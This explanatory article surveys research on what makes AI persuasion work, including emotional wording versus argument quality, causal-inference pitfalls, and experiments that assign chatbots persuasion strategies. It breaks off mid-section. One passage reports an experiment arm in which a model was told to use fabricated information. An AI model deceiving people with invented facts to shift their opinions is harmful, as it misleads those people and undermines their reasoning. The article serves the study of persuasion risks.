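# Emotional Wording or Argument: Measuring What Makes AI Persuasion Work

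## What counts as emotional framing and what counts as reasoning

Research on AI persuasion studies whether and how text from a language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, changes what people think or do. In a typical experiment, people discuss a political question with a chatbot and researchers measure how much their opinions change. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes what is probably the largest public study of this kind. Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere had more than 42,000 people in the UK argue about politics with 19 models, and attitudes moved by an average of around 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

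That figure is a total. People may have moved because the model gave them good reasons, but its emotional tone could also have moved them, or its air of certainty, or something they had heard before the conversation began. Here is one claim in four versions, with made-up figures:

- Plain: "The council should lower the speed limit on residential streets to 20 miles an hour. Slower cars injure fewer people."
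- Emotional: "The council should lower the speed limit on residential streets to 20 miles an hour, before another child lies bleeding outside her own front door. Slower cars injure fewer people."
- Absolutist: "The council absolutely must lower the speed limit on residential streets to 20 miles an hour. Slower cars always injure fewer people."
- Better evidenced: "The council should lower the speed limit on residential streets to 20 miles an hour. Slower cars injure fewer people: in towns that made the change, injuries fell by a fifth in three years, while in similar towns that kept the old limit they did not fall."

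### The terms, and how researchers measure an effect

*Affective framing* is wording that stirs emotion, such as loaded words, vivid imagery, stories or appeals to fear, without changing the claim or its supporting reasons. The emotional version above almost fits this definition, but the word "another" adds information by implying that a car has already hit a child there.

*Absolutist language*, such as "always", "never" and "completely", leaves no room for exception or doubt. Maximizers ("totally") push a claim to its limit, boosters ("very") strengthen it and hedges ("perhaps") soften it. Strong wording need not be emotional. *Persuasion, Emotion, and Language* (Rocklage, Rucker and Nordgren, 2018) scored text with a word list based on ratings from a large group of people. The raters found "wonderful" much more emotional than "perfect" (6.98 against 4.72 out of 9) but slightly less extreme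 (3.91 against 4.16 out of 4.5).

*Priming* occurs when something people hear or see before an argument changes how they respond to it without adding a reason. Telling readers in advance that a traffic engineer or a chatbot wrote the text would be an example.

*Argument quality* is how well the reasons offered support the conclusion, which depends on whether they are true, relevant and sufficient. In the better-evidenced version, most of the support comes from the comparison with towns that kept the old limit, since injuries might have been falling everywhere. *Claim density*, which some papers call information density, is the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, meaning statements that someone could check against evidence, whether or not they are true. If the writer had added that the city has 412 residential streets and last changed the limit in 1974, claim density would have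 gone up by two without strengthening the case for the lower limit.

The *persuasive effect* is the difference in average opinion between people who received a message and a control group, measured after the message. Researchers first ask participants to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each participant to talk with the persuading model or join the control group, which gets no message or an unrelated one. Afterward, everyone rates the statement again. If both groups start at an average of 45, and the first ends at 56 and the control group at 47, the persuasive effect is 9 percentage points. The control group's 2-point rise happened without the message, so it doesn't count toward the effect. The opening rating lets researchers check that the groups started with similar opinions, and it makes the estimate more precise.

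### Weighing arguments or going by cues

Long before chatbots, psychologists were studying when people are persuaded by reasons and when by something else. An influential answer is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed from the late 1970s. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), they assume that people want to hold correct opinions but cannot examine every message they meet. They call careful thinking about information relevant to the issue "elaboration". A person with the motivation and ability to elaborate takes the "central route". She tests the arguments against what she already knows, and her opinion depends on whether her thoughts about them are mostly favourable or unfavourable. If she lacks either motivation or ability, she takes the "peripheral route" and relies on a cue, such as an expert's name or a pleasant association.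 The routes are two ends of a continuum, and the more carefully people think, the less cues influence them. Petty and Cacioppo also predict that opinions changed through the central route last longer, guide behaviour better and are more resistant to counter-arguments.

In the classic test, *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) played 145 University of Missouri undergraduates a tape of a speaker arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. Half the listeners read that the change might come the following year, when it would affect them, and the rest read that it was ten years away. They were also told that the tape was based on a report by either a national commission led by a Princeton professor or a high-school class, with half the listeners given each source.

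Finally, half heard strong arguments and half heard weak ones. The strong arguments offered statistics and data, such as evidence that these exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The weak ones relied on opinion and anecdote, such as a story about a friend of the author's who had taken a comprehensive exam and now held a prestigious academic post. Every tape contained the same number of arguments, eight, because a listener can treat a long list as a cue without weighing the arguments on it.

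The table gives average attitudes in standard deviations, where zero is the average of everyone in the study. A control group of 18 students who heard no tape averaged −0.18.

| Involvement and arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|
| High involvement, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| High involvement, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Low involvement, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
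| Low involvement, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |

When the exam would affect them, strong arguments persuaded students more than weak ones by at least one standard deviation, and the source made almost no difference. When the exam was ten years away, the source mattered more. *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, 1983) found the same pattern with magazine advertisements that used sports celebrities or ordinary citizens as endorsers.

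The results don't fit the theory neatly, however. Only the two groups that heard strong arguments under high involvement differed significantly from the control group, so part of the gap between strong and weak arguments may come from weak ones putting people off. Among uninvolved students with a non-expert source, strong arguments still beat weak ones by 0.52. Petty and colleagues could not distinguish that gap from chance, but with about 18 students in each group, this is poor evidence that argument strength made no difference.

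Their manipulation check (a test of whether an experimental change altered the intended feature) showed that strong arguments raised ratings of the speaker's qualifications more than the expert label did. On an 11-point scale, the label raised the ratings from 5.7 to 6.8, while strong arguments raised them from 4.9 to 7.6. Because the arguments also affected how expert the speaker seemed, even the textbook experiment did not separate the reasons from the cue.

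### What makes an argument "strong"?

Petty and colleagues pretested their arguments, counting those that mostly provoked favourable thoughts as strong and those that mostly provoked objections as weak. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe thought this close to circular. If researchers define a strong argument as one that attentive people react well to, the finding that strong arguments persuade attentive people largely follows from the definition. He compared it to reporting that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried", a line quoted in *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002). If the strong arguments had failed to persuade, researchers could have concluded that they were not strong after all. In *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, O'Keefe points out that Petty and Cacioppo admitted they had "ignored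 the specific qualities that render some arguments cogent and others specious".

Defenders can reasonably reply that the pretest establishes only how people react when they think carefully. The 1981 experiment tested whether the gap between strong and weak arguments shrinks when the topic doesn't matter to them, which the pretest does not settle. O'Keefe also grants that anyone who reads the two sets of arguments can see that the strong ones are better, for instance in how relevant the evidence is and whether the people cited have something to gain. He thinks the most plausible hypothesis is that they persuade because they are better in these ways.

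The 2002 paper supports him on the first point. Two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, assessed eighteen arguments from the exam research using a fixed set of critical questions, such as whether another explanation was plausible. Their answers were favourable 90% of the time and unfavourable 3% of the time for the strong arguments, compared with 71% and 25% for the weak ones.

Some evidence avoids this circularity because researchers can identify the feature by reading the text. *Persuasive success and normatively desirable argumentative conduct* (2002) summarizes O'Keefe's pooled analysis of 17 studies, which found that messages with an explicit conclusion persuade slightly more than parallel messages without one (a correlation of about 0.10). According to the handbook chapter *Persuasion*, his 1998 review found that citing sources and spelling out the argument made messages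 both more credible and more persuasive. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* cites Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), which broadly confirmed the model's central prediction across 134 effects. The same page lists the criticism that the model is flexible enough to be hard to falsify.

More worryingly, "argument quality" mixes two things. In *The Role of Argument Quality in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Areni and Lutz (1988) separate argument strength from argument valence. Strength is how likely the proposal is to bring about the promised result, and valence is how much people want that result. Participants who judged Petty and Cacioppo's arguments saw a difference in valence but none in strength.

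The 2002 paper also reports an experiment on this, in which sixty Dutch students read a case for a new oral final exam. Every version promised the same benefits, but some supported them with flawed arguments. For instance, the strong version based its promise of higher starting salaries on graduates of two universities, while the weak version based it on graduates of a single hotel and catering school. The flaws made no difference to attitudes, even among students who expected to sit the exam. With fifteen readers per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. But only 2 of the 302 thoughts that the students wrote down afterwards concerned the flaws, which is harder to attribute to the small sample. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken later varied involvement, valence and strength separately in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, and again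 found that valence mattered.

So some of what researchers in this field count as persuasion by strong arguments may be persuasion by attractive promises. A good outcome is a reason for a policy only if the policy would bring it about, and readers seem not to check whether it would. A "strong" argument also doesn't have to be true. Petty and Cacioppo remark that experimenters can pick topics that allow strong arguments "even if that requires fabricating information", but an invented statistic is a bad argument even when it provokes favourable thoughts.

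### Persuasion, manipulation and the place of feeling

The difference between giving people reasons and influencing them in other ways matters because people object only to the second. For Simon, an Oxford researcher on the societal effects of AI, persuasion means giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them. In *The Persuasive Use of Emotions*, the philosopher Jamie Dow (2019) similarly holds that a speaker should convince people on grounds that help to justify the belief, and he suspects that breaches of this rule account for many or all cases of wrongful manipulation.

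Imagine two chatbots that each move opinion on the speed limit by ten points. One uses an accurate comparison between towns. The other tells readers they will have blood on their hands unless they sign by midnight, even though there is no deadline. Guilt and false urgency are examples of *manipulative cues*, which are tactics that raters or automatic classifiers label as bypassing a person's reasoning.

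Dow, following Aristotle, argues that whether an appeal is emotional doesn't settle whether it is manipulative. On his account, an emotion presents the world in a certain way: fear presents something as dangerous, and indignation presents someone as having suffered a wrong. Like a belief, an emotion can have good or bad grounds, and one with good grounds can in turn support a conclusion. Someone who hears that the dam above her town is cracking, and leaves because she is frightened, is responding to the evidence.

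Dow's main example is Sojourner Truth's 1851 speech for women's rights, which invites admiration for women's work, indignation at their treatment and ridicule of the opposition. Few people would say she should have left these appeals out. He adds that a rule against emotion would favour the speaking style of white middle-class men over that of groups with less power. But his argument depends on the claim that emotions can be justified as beliefs can, and he acknowledges that people have often struggled to see how emotion could contribute to justification.

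The elaboration likelihood model also allows feelings to be part of an argument. Petty and Cacioppo define an argument as any information that bears on what a person takes to be the merits of the case, and feelings can be among those merits. In their example, a cigarette advertisement shows riders in mountain scenery. The scenery is relevant information about the brand for a teenage smoker who cares about image, but only a pleasant peripheral cue for an older non-smoker. O'Keefe argues that relying on cues can also be rational, as when people with limited time trust an apparent expert on a question they cannot look into, even though doing so will sometimes mislead them.

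Dry prose can also mislead. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores English text for persuasive wording. It illustrates the tool with two messages against plastic pollution, one full of statistics and institutional sources, the other urgent and threatening. The tool's scores distinguish the two. But Gong and colleagues state that the scores do not show whether a claim is true or an inference valid, and that figures and named sources can make a claim appear better supported. A calm report on a dam that leaves out a crack contains no emotional language, yet it misleads readers more than a frightened report that mentions the crack.

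### The wish to persuade changes the wording

People also tend to use emotional wording when they try to persuade, whether or not it works. Rocklage's experiments, published in *Psychological Science*, suggest that they don't strip out emotion to seem reasonable, a possibility he raises in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Use Emotion to Persuade, Even When It Could Backfire*.

In the first, Rocklage and colleagues randomly assigned 1,285 people to write a five-star review of one of twenty products. Some aimed to persuade readers to buy it, and others only had to describe its good points. The persuaders chose very slightly more emotional words, averaging 5.48 on the nine-point scale against 5.38 for the other group, after adjustment for how extreme the words were. Genuine Amazon reviews of the same products averaged 5.37. The researchers could score only about 60% of the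 participants' reviews.

The second experiment found a larger shift toward emotional wording. In it, 288 people listed adjectives for a novel they had enjoyed, and some of them stood to earn a dollar for every later participant who chose it. The paid group's adjectives scored 5.06 for emotionality, compared with 4.71 for the unpaid group's, even though they were slightly less extreme. Memorizing an eight-digit number at the same time did not weaken the shift, which suggests that the shift takes little deliberate effort.

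In a preregistered fourth experiment, Rocklage and colleagues found that people kept using more emotional wording even where it might backfire. These findings concern writers, and the first two experiments did not measure whether anyone found the emotional reviews more convincing. If wanting to persuade is enough to make people's wording more emotional, a persuasive text may be emotional because its writer was trying hard to persuade, and the emotion may not be what changed the reader's mind.

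## Why the effect does not divide neatly into two shares

Suppose a chatbot's message combines a strong argument with emotional wording and moves opinion by 12 points. Even with perfect data, there may be no single correct way to divide those points between the argument and the emotional wording, because what the wording adds may depend on the argument it accompanies.

To see this, let Y(a, s) be the average opinion after people receive argument a in style s. Nobody can read a message for the first time twice, so researchers compare the averages of randomly assigned groups. Three quantities describe what they find:

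- The effect of style at a fixed argument is Y(a, emotional) − Y(a, plain).
- The effect of argument at a fixed style is Y(strong, s) − Y(weak, s).
- The interaction is the effect of style with the strong argument minus the effect of style with the weak one. If it is zero, emotion adds the same amount to both.

Here is an invented example, in points above a control group:

| | Plain | Emotional | Gain from emotion |
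|---|---|---|---|
| Weak argument | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Strong argument | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Gain from stronger argument | 4 | 8 | Interaction: 4 |

Going from the weak plain message to the strong emotional one adds 10 points. If the writer improves the argument first, that step adds 4 points and the emotion then adds 6. If the writer adds the emotion first, that step adds 2 points and the better argument then adds 8. The argument therefore accounts for 4 points in one order and 8 in the other. The difference is the 4-point interaction, which is counted toward whichever change comes last.

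The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among its contributors, averages the gain each contributor adds over the possible orders. It gives the argument 6 points and the emotion 4. The rule treats both contributors alike by splitting the interaction in half, but this split is a convention and doesn't describe anything in readers' minds. A researcher could just as reasonably report 4 points for the argument, 2 for the emotion and 4 for their interaction.

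The same figures also fit a simpler description, in which a strong argument triples the effect and emotional wording doubles it. On that multiplicative scale the two do not interact, but the points still can't be divided between them, just as a field's area can't be divided into a part due to its length and a part due to its width.

The average effect of emotion also depends on the mix of arguments. Emotion adds 2.8 points on average if four in five arguments are weak, and 5.2 if four in five are strong. Any figure for the share due to emotion therefore needs a stated comparison and, whenever emotion and argument interact, a rule for dividing the interaction. If the strong emotional message had scored 8 instead of 12, there would have been no interaction, and each of these rules would have given the argument 4 points and emotion 2. Estimating how much emotion adds to a particular argument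 requires no such rule, but it is still hard.

### When several things change at once

If an experiment tests only the weak plain message and the strong emotional one, the 10-point difference is a sound estimate of the effect of changing both the wording and the argument. But no statistical method can divide that difference between the two, even with more readers, because everyone who got the emotional wording also got the better argument. This is called a *bundled treatment*.

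Bundles are usually less obvious than this. A language model asked to make the case for a 20-mile-an-hour limit more moving might add a named victim, drop the comparison between towns and double the length. Imai and Nakamura (2024) explain in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* that language models learn which words go together in real writing, so an instruction to change one concept can also change others that usually accompany it.

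Breaking the instruction into smaller pieces helps somewhat. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes arguments in steps, for instance in favour of banning single-use plastics. At each step, a controller picks a subtopic and a rhetorical structure. If it picks the success of existing bans as the subtopic and exemplification as the structure, the next passage has to open with "For example". The system logs every choice, so researchers can see which ones appear more often in highly rated arguments.

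Bamberger and colleagues report only associations, because the controller bases each choice on the earlier ones. If it tends to choose examples after a good opening, examples will look effective even if the opening caused the effect. Choosing each step at random would remove that problem, although a single step could still change several features of the text.

### What readers infer from the tone

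Rewriting only the tone of a text may still change what readers believe about the facts. After reading a furious text about speeding, they may suppose that drivers have killed several children in the town, or that a bereaved parent wrote it. If they then favour a lower speed limit, they may be drawing that conclusion from beliefs they formed because of the anger.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call the condition that fails here *information equivalence*. It requires that, for every person, the version they receive makes no difference to their beliefs about background matters that the change is not supposed to affect. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, because it balances what the groups believed before reading, and these beliefs change during reading.

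In July 2015, Dafoe and colleagues asked 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. They randomly varied whether the text called the country a democracy, to see whether the label reduced support for attacking it. As placebo tests, they also asked about things the label should not affect, such as the country's region, religion and trade with the United States ten years earlier.

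In the basic version, the two groups gave different answers about all ten background features. People who read that the country was a democracy also thought it more likely to be rich, mostly white, mostly Christian and allied with the United States.

The researchers tried three remedies:

- Asking people to treat the situation as general, and not about a specific country, made no difference.
- Stating the country's trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences on those features and closely related ones, but large differences remained on the rest.
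- A story in which luck decided the type of government worked best. In one version the president survived an assassination attempt and the country stayed democratic. In the other he died and the army took over.

Researchers studying tone could use all of this except the first remedy. They could ask readers how many people had been injured in the town and who they thought wrote the text. They could also state both facts in every version, or tell readers that an editor had tossed a coin to choose between a plain draft and an emotional one. The coin toss would make the tone uninformative, but people rarely see an angry text with a notice that its tone was chosen at random. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that describing the chance event can change the treatment itself.

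Unequal beliefs do not always overturn a result. In the nuclear example, the democracy label reduced support for force in every design, and slightly more so in the assassination version. Whether unequal beliefs are a problem also depends on the question. A researcher predicting what happens when a chatbot writes angrily can count readers' inferences as part of the effect, but those inferences become a problem if the researcher wants to attribute the effect to the feeling of anger itself. The same applies to argument quality, since strong arguments in the 1981 exam experiment also made the speaker seem more expert.

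### Text features that nobody recorded

Some experiments use a large collection of existing texts instead of rewriting one. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer (2021) show that randomly assigning these texts to readers does not identify the effect of any feature inside them, because the random assignment does not change which features occur together in a text.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers, which Imai and Nakamura re-examine, illustrates this. 1,886 voters each rated up to four political candidates on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, after reading biographies from a pool of 1,246 taken from Wikipedia. Biographies that mentioned a military background tended to score well. But when Imai and Nakamura compared one such biography with one that didn't mention military service, the two also differed in education, marital status, family, length and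 level of detail. Any of these could affect a voter's rating.

Emotional campaign messages might also be shorter, more local or better written than plain ones. Researchers can adjust for differences they have recorded, such as length, but not for those they never noticed, such as better writing. Unlike features that always occur together, these sometimes vary separately, so a larger and more varied collection of texts helps. Fong and Grimmer recommend adjusting for features that might confound the comparison and running experiments with many versions of a text.

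Imai and Nakamura's solution uses a language model's internal representation of each text, the long list of numbers from which the model produces the words. An open model writes each text, or copies an existing one word for word, and the researchers save this representation. They then train a neural network to condense it into the features that predict readers' ratings, apart from the feature under study. They compare texts that are similar in those features but differ in the one under study, such as military background. The researchers don't have to name the confounding features in advance. In simulations based on the biographies, the method had less bias than leading alternatives.

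Isolating the effect of one feature of a text depends on an assumption that Imai and Nakamura call *separability*: the feature can be changed without changing anything else that affects the rating. Military service plausibly meets this condition, but fear may not. If a text makes people afraid of a cracking dam by describing the crack, removing the fear means removing the evidence. Imai and Nakamura suggest checking for this problem by estimating how likely each text is to contain the feature given its other features. Estimates close to 0 or 1 suggest that the feature rarely varies independently of the others.

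The method also requires researchers to choose which feature to test. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) instead searches a space of modifiable features for contrasts that causally affect the outcome, which could identify features that nobody had thought to record.

### Why measuring readers' emotions is not enough

*Mediation analysis* tries to estimate how much of a message's effect passes through an intermediate step, such as the reader's anger. Researchers randomly assign people a version of the message and measure how angry each reader felt. The usual method then multiplies how much the emotional version raised anger by how much support rises with anger among people who read the same version.

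Suppose the emotional version raises anger by 10 points, and each extra point of anger goes with 0.3 points more support for the speed limit. The method then attributes 3 points of persuasion to anger. Random assignment establishes that the emotional version caused the rise in anger, but not that anger caused the extra support. Parents of young children, for example, may get angrier at the text and also favour lower limits for unrelated reasons. If that accounts for the whole association, anger contributed nothing. The researcher can adjust for parenthood if the survey asked about it, but has to assume that no other common cause remains. Adjustment is harder still when the message itself affects a common cause, such as how closely people read.

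The political scientists John Bullock, Donald Green and Shang Ha made this case in a 2010 article, *Yes, But What's the Mechanism?* They also warned that experiments that manipulate the intermediate variable don't fully solve the problem. A film clip that makes people angry may also make them sad or attentive, so its effect on opinion could not be attributed to anger alone.

Differences between people cause another difficulty. Suppose the message raises anger by 20 points in half the readers, but anger has no effect on their opinions. The other half would change their opinions by 0.4 points for each point of anger, but the message doesn't make them angry. The average increase in anger is 10 points, and the average response is 0.2 points per point of anger. Multiplying these averages gives an estimate of 2 points of persuasion through anger, even though anger persuaded none of the readers.

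The same is true when researchers estimate how much of an effect passes through maximizers, such as "totally", in a message. They may randomly assign the instruction that produced the text, but not how often those words appear in it.

### Rewriting, and rewriting again

A *counterfactual rewrite* avoids some of these problems by presenting one argument in two versions that differ only in one feature, such as emotional tone. Both versions should have the same conclusion, reasons, figures and sources. They should also express the same degree of confidence, because "may reduce injuries" and "will reduce injuries" are different claims. Length, order, grammar and apparent author should match too. The difference in emotion must be large enough for readers to notice, which requires a manipulation check.

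Language models preserve an argument's content fairly well when they change its emotional wording. In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o rephrase arguments to add or remove emotion, in up to five rounds, stopping once an automatic classifier gave the intended label. Crowd workers then compared 50 rewrites with their originals and rated their similarity 4.5 out of 5 on average, where 5 meant identical content in a different style and 4 meant the same claims with minor differences in detail. So raters saw some changes in content, and even a small change can matter, like the word "another" in the emotional speed-limit text.

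Models also make unrequested changes when they rewrite text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (*RATE*, 2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos when they asked it to change something else. They were studying reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, but human readers may notice tidier prose too. Comparing an original text with its rewrite therefore combines the effect of the intended change with any effect of the tidying.

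Their solution is to rewrite twice. Applied to tone, it would work like this. A model turns an emotional text into a plain one, then turns the plain version back into an emotional one. The researcher compares these two rewrites and leaves the original out of it, so that both texts carry the model's traces. If R is the reader's response and Re(y, s) is text y rewritten in style s, the estimate from an emotional original y is:

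R(Re(Re(y, plain), emotional)) − R(Re(y, plain))

If a text was originally plain, the model first adds emotion and then removes it. With human readers, R would be an average, and a different group of people would read each version.

Reber and colleagues tested double rewriting on whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these, which began "It wsa great to see smoe", scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing those two scores would wrongly suggest that the vowel lowered the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with "It" again, the typos stayed fixed and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across the whole set of reviews, the single-rewrite estimate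 moved away from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that rewriting twice works under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must not depend on the target feature. Fixing typos probably satisfies both. Emotional rewriting is less likely to, because a model may invent a grieving mother when it adds emotion and cut her when it removes emotion. The two rewrites would then differ in content as well as tone, and rewriting twice would not cancel the difference. They tested the method on reward models and a sentiment classifier, so it is still unclear how well it works with human readers.

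### A full factorial experiment, and its size

A *full factorial* experiment presents every argument in every style. The smallest useful version has the four messages from the invented example and a control group. The strong and weak arguments should differ in a way an outsider can identify, such as whether they include the comparison between towns. All four messages should go through the same rewriting process.

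Manipulation checks should measure how emotional and how well argued readers find the texts in all four groups, since the emotional versions might also seem better argued. Placebo questions would show whether the tone had changed readers' beliefs about the facts or the author. The researchers would also need many topics and several texts for each combination, because a study with only four texts would reveal little about emotion in general, even with thousands of readers.

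Even setting aside differences between texts, the experiment needs many readers. Suppose N people are divided equally among the four messages, and their opinions have a standard deviation of σ after adjusting for their opening ratings. Each group's average then has a variance of 4σ²/N. The average effect of emotion is the mean of two groups minus the mean of the other two, so its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 2σ/√N. The interaction is the difference between two differences, without averaging, so its standard error is twice as large, at 4σ/√N.

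For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. With σ at 20 points, an assumed figure, the four groups together need this many readers:

| Quantity | Size in points | Readers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of argument | 6 | 348 |
| Average effect of emotion | 4 | 784 |
| Interaction, as in the example | 4 | 3,136 |
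| Interaction half as large | 2 | 12,544 |
| Interaction a quarter as large | 1 | 50,176 |

Detecting an interaction half the size of a main effect takes 16 times as many people as detecting the main effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman made this rule the title of a 2018 blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect would have only about a 10% chance of detecting that interaction.

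*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* explains that the number of readers needed also depends on the form of the interaction. Emotion might help strong arguments and hurt weak ones, help only the strong ones, or help both but the weak ones less. In the invented example, which is of the last kind, detecting the 6-point effect of emotion on the strong argument alone would take 348 readers, but showing that the effect is smaller for the weak argument would take nine times as many. The statistics blog Data Colada gives a similar ratio. If a second factor removes 70% of an effect, a study that needed 100 people in two groups needs 800 in four.

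Researchers with smaller samples sometimes find a significant effect of emotion with strong arguments and no significant effect with weak ones, and conclude that emotion works only when the argument is good. Data Colada lists this faulty inference among the likely reasons so many interaction studies appear to succeed. Suppose the two effects are 5 and 3 points, each with a standard error of 2. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 2 points with a standard error of 2.8, which could easily arise by chance.

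## Experiments that tell the model which tactic to use

A researcher can compare persuasive tactics by asking a language model to use them. She writes a set of *strategy prompts*, each instructing the model to persuade people in a particular way, such as by telling stories or citing evidence. For each participant, the survey software picks one prompt at random and adds it to the model's instructions before the conversation. Participants don't see the prompt. After the conversations, the researcher compares average opinion between the groups assigned to different prompts.

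A model can hold thousands of conversations under the same instruction, while human persuaders differ in skill and depart from their scripts. Researchers randomly assign an instruction to each person's chatbot, so a reliable difference in opinion between the groups is an effect of the instruction.

These experiments measure the effect of an instruction, which may differ from the effect of the tactic itself. A model may follow only part of the instruction or follow it badly, and it may change its facts, length and tone at the same time. Similarly, a clinical trial that randomizes prescriptions measures the effect of prescribing a drug, which may differ from the effect of taking it because some patients don't take the pills and others start exercising after seeing the doctor.

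### Eight prompts and 707 political issues

The largest comparison of strategy prompts comes from the British study that Simon describes, which *Science* published in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses, some of them from people who took part more than once. Each person discussed a political issue with a model, which argued for a position from a politically balanced set of 707. Conversations could run from two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. For each conversation, the researchers randomly chose one of eight prompts:

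| Prompt | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information | Present a lot of high-quality facts and evidence |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views and listen first, then argue |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative |
| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar or important ones |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the person's core moral values |
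| Debate | Combine rhetorical techniques found in UK parliamentary debates |
| Mega | Choose freely among the six tactics above, or use none |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible, with no tactic named |

The information prompt worked best. It moved opinion by 10.60 points relative to the control group, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34 points. In a direct comparison, the gap between the two was 2.29 points (95% confidence interval 1.84 to 2.75). The second-best prompt beat the basic prompt by 1.37 points (0.92 to 1.81). Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

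Storytelling therefore added at most 1.37 points to the basic prompt, at least 0.9 points less than information did. The same limits apply to the mega prompt, even though the information tactic was among its options. Models free to choose their tactics either didn't settle on the most effective one or mixed it with weaker ones.

This ranking averages over hundreds of issues and many models, so it doesn't depend on a handful of texts. Dropout could still have biased it. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after being assigned to a condition, and there was some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. If people who disliked a chatbot's stories tended to leave, storytelling would look more persuasive than it was. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore repeated their analyses assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and their key results held.

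The differences between prompts are smaller than some differences between models. The newer of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the older one, although the two apparently differed only in the later stages of their training. That gap is larger than the one between the basic prompt and the best prompt.

### None of the eight prompts asks for emotion

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that facts and evidence persuaded people more than several popular psychological strategies did, "at least as implemented by current AI". As the researchers describe them, none of the prompts includes an instruction to use loaded words, vivid imagery or appeals to fear, so the result doesn't show that facts persuade people more than emotion does.

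Storytelling and moral reframing come closest, but both change what the model argues as well as how it sounds. For example, a model arguing for a 20-mile-an-hour limit to someone who values local self-government might say that residents are entitled to set the rules for their own streets. That adds a reason for the limit, and the model could give it in flat prose. A story about a driver who stopped in time because he was going slowly is emotional, but it is also weak evidence for the limit. The information prompt doesn't keep emotion out either, because a checkable fact, such as the number of children killed on a road, may upset people more than emotional wording does.

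The basic prompt also makes a poor zero point. A model that has been asked only to be persuasive will already use some mixture of facts, moral appeals and stories, so a more specific prompt changes the mixture. Here is an invented example. Suppose a conversation has room for ten points, each fact adds 1 point of persuasion and each moral appeal adds 0.5:

| Prompt | Facts | Moral appeals | Persuasive effect |
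|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Basic | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Moral reframing | 2 | 8 | 6 |

The moral reframing prompt scored 2 points below the basic prompt, even though every moral appeal in the conversation persuaded people. It did badly because the moral appeals took the place of facts. A campaign choosing between these instructions should still pick the information prompt, but it would be wrong to conclude from the table that moral appeals don't work or that they put people off.

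The ranking may also depend on how well the models carried out their instructions. Several tactics seem harder for a chatbot than for a person. A chatbot has no personal experiences to share, and the consent form had warned participants that they might be talking to an AI. A story about "my neighbour's little boy" loses much of its force if the listener suspects that an AI is telling it. Deep canvassing comes from doorstep campaigning, where a volunteer spends much of a conversation listening to a voter. In a seven-turn text chat, a model that uses the first three turns to ask questions has only four left to make its case. A skilled human canvasser might have produced a different ranking, and so might a model trained to tell good stories.

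Researchers need to check how an instruction changed what the model wrote. In one arm of the experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues told Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. This raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points over the standard information prompt. Persuasion fell by 0.73 points, a difference that chance could easily explain. Telling this model to lie therefore didn't make it more persuasive, but because accuracy changed so little, the result is weak evidence about how persuasive lies are.

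Researchers could run the same check on storytelling by asking readers who do not know the prompt to rate how moving and believable the stories in the conversations are. If the stories were good but still persuaded people less than facts did, the case against storytelling would be much stronger. Researchers could also give the model true stories by human writers, so that the test did not depend on how well the model invents them.

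### The same instruction on newer models

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested whether the information prompt helps most models on most topics, as it should if information is simply the best tactic. They used Hackenburg and colleagues' exact wording in two experiments, run in August and November 2025 with 12,988 and 6,157 participants. Both concerned American policies: raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, and letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states offer their residents.

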